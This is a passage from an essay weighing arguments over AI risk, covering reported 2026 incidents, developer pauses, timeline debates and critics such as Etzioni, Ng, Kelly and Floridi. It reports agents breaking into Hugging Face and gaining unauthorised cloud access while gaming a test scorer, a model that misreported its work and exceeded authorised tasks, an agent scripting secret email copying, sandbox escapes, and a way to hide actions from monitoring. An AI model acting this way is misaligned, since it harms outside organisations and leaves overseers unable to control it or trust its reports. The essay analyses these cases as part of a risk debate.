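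His paper also doesn't show that the risk is small. Carlsmith put a rough number on each step of his argument, from the feasibility of powerful agents by 2070 to an existential catastrophe, with each number conditional on the steps before it:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

He later raised the total to more than 10%. Thorstad's complaint applies mainly to the third and fourth factors, which are how hard alignment is and whether misaligned systems will seek power. Cutting both to 10% reduces the total to about 0.2%, or one in 500. These totals are products of guesses, so they are weak evidence, but one in 500 is still a high risk for a disaster of that size. To bring the figure close to zero, we would need positive evidence that training reliably produces machines with values like Thorstad's.

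### The break-in at Hugging Face

For a long time both sides based their arguments mostly on hypothetical machines. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them instead worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

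Two members of METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The finer details are less certain than the scale, because OpenAI could redact the report and the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

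Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly because of a fault in the test.

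The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud. Other companies' models did similar things on a smaller scale. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists tests in 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations and a Google Gemini model entered those of three companies. It attributes both cases to misconfigured test environments.

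### A warning, or a badly run test?

Russell counts the July events as a "significant loss of control", Hindustan Times reports. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, goes further and says that, compared with the cheating AI models were known for six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, so her figure is better read as a sign of alarm than as evidence. Her underlying point is that the agents cooperated in large numbers, over several days, on an aim their developers had not given them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

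Others blame the company. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described an ordinary containment failure in a way that advertised its product, and that the models got out "because someone left the door open". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident and that the models have no autonomy or intent. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London calls it "specification gaming", a long-documented behavior in which a system satisfies the letter of a test but defeats its purpose.

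The evidence of human error is strong. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and that staff decided not to stop the test. That decision helps explain how the attack could happen, but not why the AI attempted it. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting results by unintended methods. This is the mistake Wiener described, so blaming OpenAI's training supports his argument.

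The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagrees that the agents went rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. But Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, says in the same article that hacking another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Neither man attributes malice to the agents, and the control argument doesn't depend on malice either, since the cancer machine has none.

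In a small experiment, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He took this as evidence that language models understand people's wishes too well to pursue a badly worded goal to disastrous ends. But in the July incident, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. A model's moral understanding in conversation is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

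Some of the evidence favours Thorstad, however. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the investigators' report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious. Such refusals were apparently rare, since most of the agents in contact with one another at the height of the attack joined it. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the report suggests that they sought lasting power over anyone. The July attack is therefore evidence for Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue useful means at other people's expense, but it is very little evidence for the third, which concerns catastrophe.

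### The release OpenAI shelved

In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

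There were no servers for this model to break into, and the company found a fault and held back its product, as LeCun would expect. The reason for the fault is less reassuring. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, and Jain said it was hard to combine that persistence with staying inside permitted limits. Commercial pressure works against a high v, because customers pay for persistence and a model made to defer to people more often will also stop and ask more often.

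Tests don't yet give developers a clear picture of the problem. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in OpenAI's own test after the July incident, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol did better when the UK's AI Security Institute put the models in simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation. Even so, Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test did not carry over to the institute's scenarios.

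OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The next day OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

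## Why prepare before the machine exists?

OpenAI is still looking for the cause of that behaviour, and faults of this kind take time to understand. Premise 4 of the case for concern is that people should begin such work before strong AI exists. Waiting to start until there is a clear sign that strong AI is close is safe only if that sign leaves enough time to prepare.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose strong AI has a 20% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, with every year equally likely. Suppose also that preparation takes ten years and the sign comes two years ahead. People who wait for the sign will finish their safeguards eight years late, whenever the machine arrives, so they run the full 20% chance of meeting it unprepared. People who start today meet it unprepared only if it comes in the first ten years, a 10% chance. If one unprepared arrival in ten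 ends in catastrophe, and one prepared arrival in a hundred, the risks are

waiting: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%

starting now: 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 1.1%.

If a critic thinks 20% is far too high and uses 2% instead, both risks fall by a factor of ten. Starting now is still safer, by about one chance in 1,100, and the question is then whether that is worth the money. To make waiting just as safe, the critic would have to show that the warning will last ten years, that preparation takes only two, or that work done before the sign achieves nothing. Someone confident that strong AI is at least 50 years away could also wait 40 years before starting ten years of preparation. That choice depends on the earliest plausible arrival, which may be decades before the middle of a forecast.

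In the example, preparation gives no protection until it is finished. In practice, five years of work would give some protection, which favours an early start. There is also a case for leaving some of the work to later researchers, who will know more about the machine and waste less effort.

### Etzioni's 25 years

Early critics argued mostly that strong AI was too far off to worry about. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) lists nine replies he had written to sceptics, six of them about timelines.

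In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the AAAI ask 193 of its fellows when they thought we would achieve superintelligence as Nick Bostrom defines it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. In MIT Technology Review, Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

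Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom's argument had never depended on an early date either. He writes in his book that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near.

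They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure deserves some caution, since only 29 of the 100 replied and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which noted this when it announced the article. But the argument about distance doesn't depend on either survey.

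In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and insisted that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years away" to "no threat". In an interview with Inverse, he conceded that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. So he and Russell disagree mainly about how long preparation takes. Someone who answered "more than 25 years" in 2016 and meant 30 was thinking of 2046. They would need to start preparing by 2036 if preparation takes ten years, and now if it takes twenty.

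### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that strong AI is too far off to work on now. In 2015 he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both problems might be serious in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was still using the comparison when Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs.

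Ng claimed that the danger is centuries away and that nobody knows how to work on it yet. If the first claim is right, he can reasonably ignore the danger, even if preparation takes fifty years. His evidence was that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms. The gap was fair evidence that the methods of 2015 were inadequate, but weak evidence of how soon people would find better ones.

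In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argued for preparing early by comparing strong AI to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long one will take. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He wrote that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there.

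Russell's asteroid analogy favors his argument a little too much, because astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming and when. It shows that a distant date is no reason to delay when preparation is slow and the danger is certain. If the danger is uncertain, the same reasoning applies, but its strength is proportional to the danger's probability. His revised Mars story is better because it explains why people might arrive unprepared even if nobody had been foolish about the date.

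### No fire alarm

Waiting also requires people to recognise the sign. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they would not. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish in front of others, and that a fire alarm helps because everybody learns at once that leaving is acceptable. He expects every sign of approaching strong AI to be more like smoke under a door, which people can always explain away.

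He cites cases in which even the inventors misjudged the time left. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Rutherford similarly dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine." A reader of the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. You should expect to need 20 more rolls when you start, and still expect 20 more just before the roll that succeeds. If progress depends on unpredictable discoveries, a sensible forecaster may get no warning either.

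Yudkowsky's examples are all surprises, so we can't use them to estimate how often inventions arrive without warning. Not all progress is like the die, either, since METR's time horizons rose fairly steadily for years. His narrower claim, that no sign will win general agreement, has held up well so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the feats that people once proposed as signs, and says machines achieved them without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute, though, because a single prominent sceptic is enough to stop a sign from counting as generally agreed.

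The time people spend arguing about a warning sign reduces the time left to prepare. If a sign gives two years' notice and people dispute it for eighteen months, six months remain.

### Etzioni's canaries in 2026

In 2020 Etzioni answered the question he had left open in 2016. He named four warning signs, which he called "canaries", and said that if one appeared we would still have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. A forum post, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, reproduces his article with objections to almost every paragraph.

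Etzioni's first canary was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager does this when she wants independence, decides to learn to drive, notices that she parks badly and practises parking. Etzioni thought machines could not do any part of this. Agents now choose data, write training code and run experiments to improve other models, but people still supervise them and do most of the high-level planning, so the agents only partly meet his description.

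Self-driving cars were the second, and Etzioni said they would count only when they reached human-level driving. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and their largest operator, Waymo, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have there. But the taxis work only in areas the company has prepared for, a limit human drivers don't have.

The third canary was an AI doctor able to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Google's experimental system AMIE interviewed actors playing patients, and specialists rated its consultations above those of family doctors on most measures. The consultations were by text, which suits a language model and excludes physical examination, so the result covers only part of a doctor's job.

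Etzioni's fourth warning sign, a program that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, has already appeared. He gave the example of telling Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. Less than three years after his article appeared, ChatGPT could discuss that problem and many other topics.

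Milestones that arrive out of order are a poor guide to how much time remains before human-level AI. Etzioni rejected the full Turing test as a canary, or early warning, because passing it would show that human-level AI had already arrived. GPT-4.5 then passed a five-minute version while the self-driving cars and AI doctors he had chosen as canaries were still unfinished. *Artificial Canaries* proposes a more careful method, which looks for the abilities that many others depend on, but it describes the method as a prototype.

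Etzioni wrote that Ng was "entirely correct" until the canaries, or early warning signs, started dying. By that standard, the time to prepare came with ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years later, developers still have no reliable way to control their models, which counts against his claim that there would be "ample time" to prepare.

### Pascal's wager

Etzioni also objected that preparing for a very unlikely disaster because it would be so terrible is a modern version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to live as a Christian even if God probably doesn't exist, because wrongly rejecting God could mean eternal hell. Any probability above zero, however small, gives an infinite expected loss when multiplied by an infinite loss. Etzioni replied that a god who sends Christians to hell is also possible. The same arithmetic then favours both living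 as a Christian and not doing so, which means it can justify anything.

This is a good objection to multiplying a one-in-a-billion chance by all the people who might ever live, and to Tilli's appeal to "even the remote possibility" of catastrophe. But the worked example above uses ordinary probabilities and no infinite losses. According to the forum reply, people buckle their seat belts and insure their houses against less likely events. Davidson's sceptical 5% for AGI by 2100 is much higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments, though we still have to multiply it by the chance of serious harm.

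Preparation could backfire, and that risk is a realistic counterpart to the hostile god. Safety research might make AI more useful, attract investment and lead to the dangerous machine being built sooner. Judging this risk requires evidence about particular kinds of work, and some now exists.

### Preparing for an unknown design

Ng's second claim, that nobody could productively work on the problem yet, was about half right. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, wanted to train machines towards goals that people can recognise but can't write down. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what the person wanted. A second program learned to give each clip a score R such that

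P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If one clip scores a point more than another, a person should prefer it 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever raised its score. Without anyone having to define a backflip, it learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Five years later OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique became part of ChatGPT. So safety research on toy robots proved useful for a kind of machine that the researchers did not yet have. But the technique did not solve alignment. It also helped make chatbots a commercial success and so probably sped up the AI race, as a sceptic might have predicted.

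Yudkowsky's own institute had less success with its 2014 research programme, which studied idealised agents that maximise an explicit mathematical goal. One project looked for a goal that would make an agent accept being switched off but give it no reason to press the switch itself. None of the proposals in the institute's 2015 paper met all the requirements. Even a solution would have been hard to use, because today's developers don't write their models' goals as formulas. The project did define the off-switch problem clearly, and some of its mathematics may yet prove useful, but in 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

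Some preparation hardly depends on the design. Any powerful model needs outside inspectors, protection from theft, and someone with the authority to stop it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. If he is right about their speed, the institutional part of this work may take longest, and it can begin before anyone knows the design.

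### What developers did when the warnings came

AI companies once promised in advance what they would do when a warning sign appeared. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 named dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and committed the company to pause if its models reached them before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a year. Setting such thresholds was a sensible answer to Yudkowsky, because the company decides what a sign means before it appears. The approach depends on tests that detect the capability in time, and on the company keeping its word when that becomes expensive.

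In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But competitors are usually close behind, so the exception would apply most of the time.

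A coordinated pause would itself need preparation, according to 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), they wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and the world lacks the tools to slow them all together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

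OpenAI paused training twice, both times after its agents had already caused trouble. Axios reported a two-week halt to some of its training in August. In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

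Eleven days gave OpenAI time to find and fix many security flaws, more than critics of voluntary measures might have expected, but didn't give outsiders enough time to check the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a review earlier in the year, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

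Amodei argued for a slower pace across the industry in "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. He promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in "OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators", but said their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

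In a sequel on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and was not responding to an incident. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new leading model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

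An early delay is closer to what premise 4 recommends than a pause after a break-in, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can confirm the new one. It adds that the prospectus for Anthropic's November stock listing had already mentioned the delay, and that new products kept appearing on schedule. The prospectus also supports Anthropic's claim, since the company could face legal consequences for a false statement there.

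Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, the United States can't slow down for long enough alone without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause and a serious attempt at an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he has said that Anthropic will delay its own training run further if its safeguards are still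 inadequate in January.

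## Is strong AI a science-fiction myth?

Delaying a training run makes sense only if there is something to be afraid of, and some critics put strong AI in the same category as vampires. At full strength, their objection combines four claims: that the concept has no definite meaning, that the prospect is wildly implausible, that the story comes from fiction and religion, and that people keep telling it because it brings them money and power. Each claim needs its own answer. A story can enrich the people who tell it and still be true, and a perfectly well-defined machine can still be a fantasy. (None of the four depends on the supposed proofs that strong AI is impossible, so the objection survives the failure of those proofs.)

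### Smarter than a squirrel

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, attacked the concept of strong AI in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and zoologists have no scale on which to rank a squirrel, a parrot and an octopus. Kelly adds that engineers can't optimise everything at once. After 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of artificial minds, and thinks there will be hundreds of new kinds, none of them general.

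Kelly is right that there is often no answer to whether a machine is smarter than a person. The machine is indisputably smarter only if it is ahead on every ability. If it had an even chance of being ahead on each of ten independent abilities, its chance of being ahead on all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

A machine can be dangerous without being indisputably smarter than people. Russell answers Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's rule, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. The outcome of a conflict depends on the relevant abilities, whether or not they can be combined into a single measure of intelligence.

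The definition of strong AI doesn't need a scale either. It sets a threshold for each mental task, roughly what a competent person can do, and a machine qualifies if it reaches practically all of them. An examiner can likewise pass a trainee pilot without deciding how many good landings are worth one good take-off.

Kelly's point about trade-offs is better, since a system designed for everything may well be worse at chess than a chess program. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues, however, that many limits on evolved minds need not apply to machines. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on energy from food, while a data centre can take up several fields. An agent can also run a chess program when it needs one, much as a person uses a calculator.

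Two of Kelly's other claims look weak. He wrote that there was no evidence of AI doubling in power at regular intervals by any measure. METR has since found that one measure, its time horizon, has doubled about every seven months over the long run. Kelly could fairly object that this doesn't measure intelligence, but his claim covered any measure. He also argued that nothing physical is infinite and that human intelligence might already be at the maximum. Russell lists the argument about infinity among those that "hardly merit refutation". A finite limit can still be far above human intelligence, and signals in human nerves travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, much slower than signals in electronics.

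In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a similar complaint about the industry's own term, AGI. They argue that it has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Apple earns roughly that much in a year, largely by selling phones, so a definition of AGI can be quite exact without measuring mental ability.

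*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. It includes "strong AI" among the disputed terms. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in the field, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it has never seen. It argues that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI.

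They also compare AGI with privacy, which scholars have never agreed how to define, and they think such disagreement can be healthy because it reflects differences in values. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that strong AI is a myth, since privacy can be invaded even though scholars disagree about what it is. The complaint about definitions is strongest against forecasts and announcements. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that some definitions require only human-level intelligence and others a new form of superintelligent life. But whatever people call it, a machine that could run a company, find security holes in a bank's software and plan a laboratory's experiments is definite enough to worry about.

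### Floridi's teapot

Luciano Floridi accepts that strong AI makes sense as a concept but denies that anybody should expect it to exist. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) compares believers to someone who insists that a china teapot is orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, Bertrand Russell's example of a claim that nobody can disprove and nobody should take seriously. Floridi grants that an ultraintelligent machine would put us in deep trouble, but says the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would put us in deeper trouble. He therefore accepts much of premise 3, that the effects could be very bad, and objects mainly to premise 2, about the chance that anyone builds it.

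The comparison with an orbiting teapot was always slightly unfair, because companies are spending enormous sums on AI and nobody is trying to put a teapot into orbit. Investment on that scale is a reason to watch for strong AI. Floridi also said he would change his mind if something in computer science made such a machine "even remotely plausible". In 2022 he thought smart technologies had no more intelligence than an abacus, which has none, and that combining them would not produce any. But one method has now been improving general-purpose models for years. It may stop short of strong AI, but it meets his low standard of remote plausibility.

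In 2013 Eric Schmidt of Google said many people in AI expected a computer to pass Turing's test within five years. Floridi bet against it, promising to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest, by 16 July 2018. No program did. In 2022 he wrote that programs were still using tricks from the 1960s and still failing. He said AI would be like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours, for any realistically foreseeable future. ChatGPT appeared that November, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version of Turing's test less than three years after he wrote this.

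A writer in The New York Review of Books suspects that most people who say AI has passed the Turing test have never run the real test, which is a conversation, and mean only that they can't tell AI-written text from a person's. The experiment with GPT-4.5 did use conversations, though short ones. Floridi considers the test a very low bar, necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so a pass wouldn't convince him that strong AI is near. But it does show that he badly misjudged how soon machines would pass.

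In more recent remarks, published by Public Seminar (2025), Floridi calls the belief that AI understands things "a new form of animism", like seeing faces in clouds. He thinks digital machines have separated the ability to act successfully from intelligence, so that a program can win at Go with no more understanding than a dishwasher has of plates. If he is right, machines can do tasks without any intelligence, and nothing in his account limits how many. A machine that did practically every mental task without understanding any of them would still be strong AI in the ability sense, so this argument makes such a machine easier to imagine.

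He makes a better point about where machines succeed when he says people have "enveloped" the world in sensors, data and devices until it suits machines that understand nothing. Driverless taxis, which run in prepared areas, fit this description. The internet fits it even better, because people built it for software from the beginning. But it also connects banks, hospitals and power companies, so a machine confined to the internet could still do a great deal of harm.

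Floridi also makes fun of people who extend growth curves forever. He quotes a calculation in *The Economist* that American turkeys, whose average weight rose from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30, would at that rate be as big as people in another 150 years. The same objection applies to anyone who treats METR's doubling time as a law of nature. But breeders can explain roughly why turkeys can't keep growing forever, while nobody yet knows where current AI methods will stop improving.

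### What Larson and Mitchell got right

Erik Larson gives a more specific reason for doubt in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He distinguishes deduction, which draws out what the premises already imply, and induction, which generalises from many cases, from what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, which is guessing the explanation of something puzzling. For example, a woman who sees a wet pavement guesses that it has rained, then notices her neighbour's hose and reconsiders. Larson argues that AI works by induction from data, that abduction can't be reduced to induction, and that nobody knows how to program it. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), he also thinks there is no clear path to general intelligence because researchers neglect the hard work on it in favour of practical applications. They reply that he may be right,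 but that safety work needs all the time it can get.

ARC-AGI-3 is largely a test of abduction because its rules are hidden and its goals unstated, and GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on it even with the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's agents also used abduction to guess how their scorer worked. They guessed wrong, but people's abductive guesses can be wrong too. Larson's claim that existing methods can't produce such inferences is therefore wrong, at least in simple games and software. He is still right that nobody has a theory of abduction. Developers got some of the ability without one, and they can't say how far it extends.

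Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, does not call strong AI a myth. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that people in the field keep expecting it too soon because of four fallacies.

One mistake Mitchell describes is to treat any success in AI as a first step towards general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson led to nothing much more general. But ChatGPT grew out of the GPT-3 line of models, and later models do far more kinds of work, so GPT-3 may have been a step towards general intelligence.

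Another fallacy is to assume that what people find hard must be hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. People underestimate how hard perceiving and moving are because they do both without thinking. This part of Mitchell's paper has held up best. Astra is much better at research-level mathematics than at automating office workflows, and robots remain clumsy. Mitchell also criticizes researchers for thinking of intelligence as separate from the body. That is a good reason to expect machines to have trouble with physical skills, but a weaker reason to expect them to have trouble with mathematics or fraud.

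Mitchell borrows the remaining fallacy, the "wishful mnemonic", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained that a programmer who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove. He suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anybody that it understands. Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. A machine may beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by picking up statistical shortcuts, and journalists then report that computers read better than we do. The warning is useful to anyone reading an AI company's press releases, but it applies to how we describe machines, not to what they do. The July agents broke into Hugging Face, whatever we call their plan.

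Mitchell also expected the field's cycle of "springs" and "winters" to continue. Funding had collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and when she finished her doctorate in 1990 she was warned to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. No winter has come since 2021, though one still could. The first page of her paper names three technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected. Conversational companions have since arrived, self-driving cars have arrived in some cities, and housekeeping robots are still mostly a promise. This mixed record doesn't support confident dates for strong AI, but it is some evidence that the field isn't chasing a fantasy.

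### H. G. Wells and the atomic bomb

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) objects less to the technology than to the way people talk about it. In *The Myth Of AI*, he says the idea of AI adds a layer of religious thinking to what should be a technical field. His main example is machine translation, where researchers spent three decades looking for a compact algorithm that could translate from dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere succeeded by matching phrases against enormous collections of human translations. These services need new examples every day because slang and current events change, and the millions of translators who supply them are unpaid. Lanier says that presenting the result as an independent intelligent being hides those people, and he compares the companies to a priesthood that tells people to build pyramids for a god.

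This is a serious complaint about wages and credit, and it also applies to large language models, since they learn from text that other people wrote. But it doesn't affect what the machines can do, so a system built from chemists' unpaid work could still help somebody make nerve gas.

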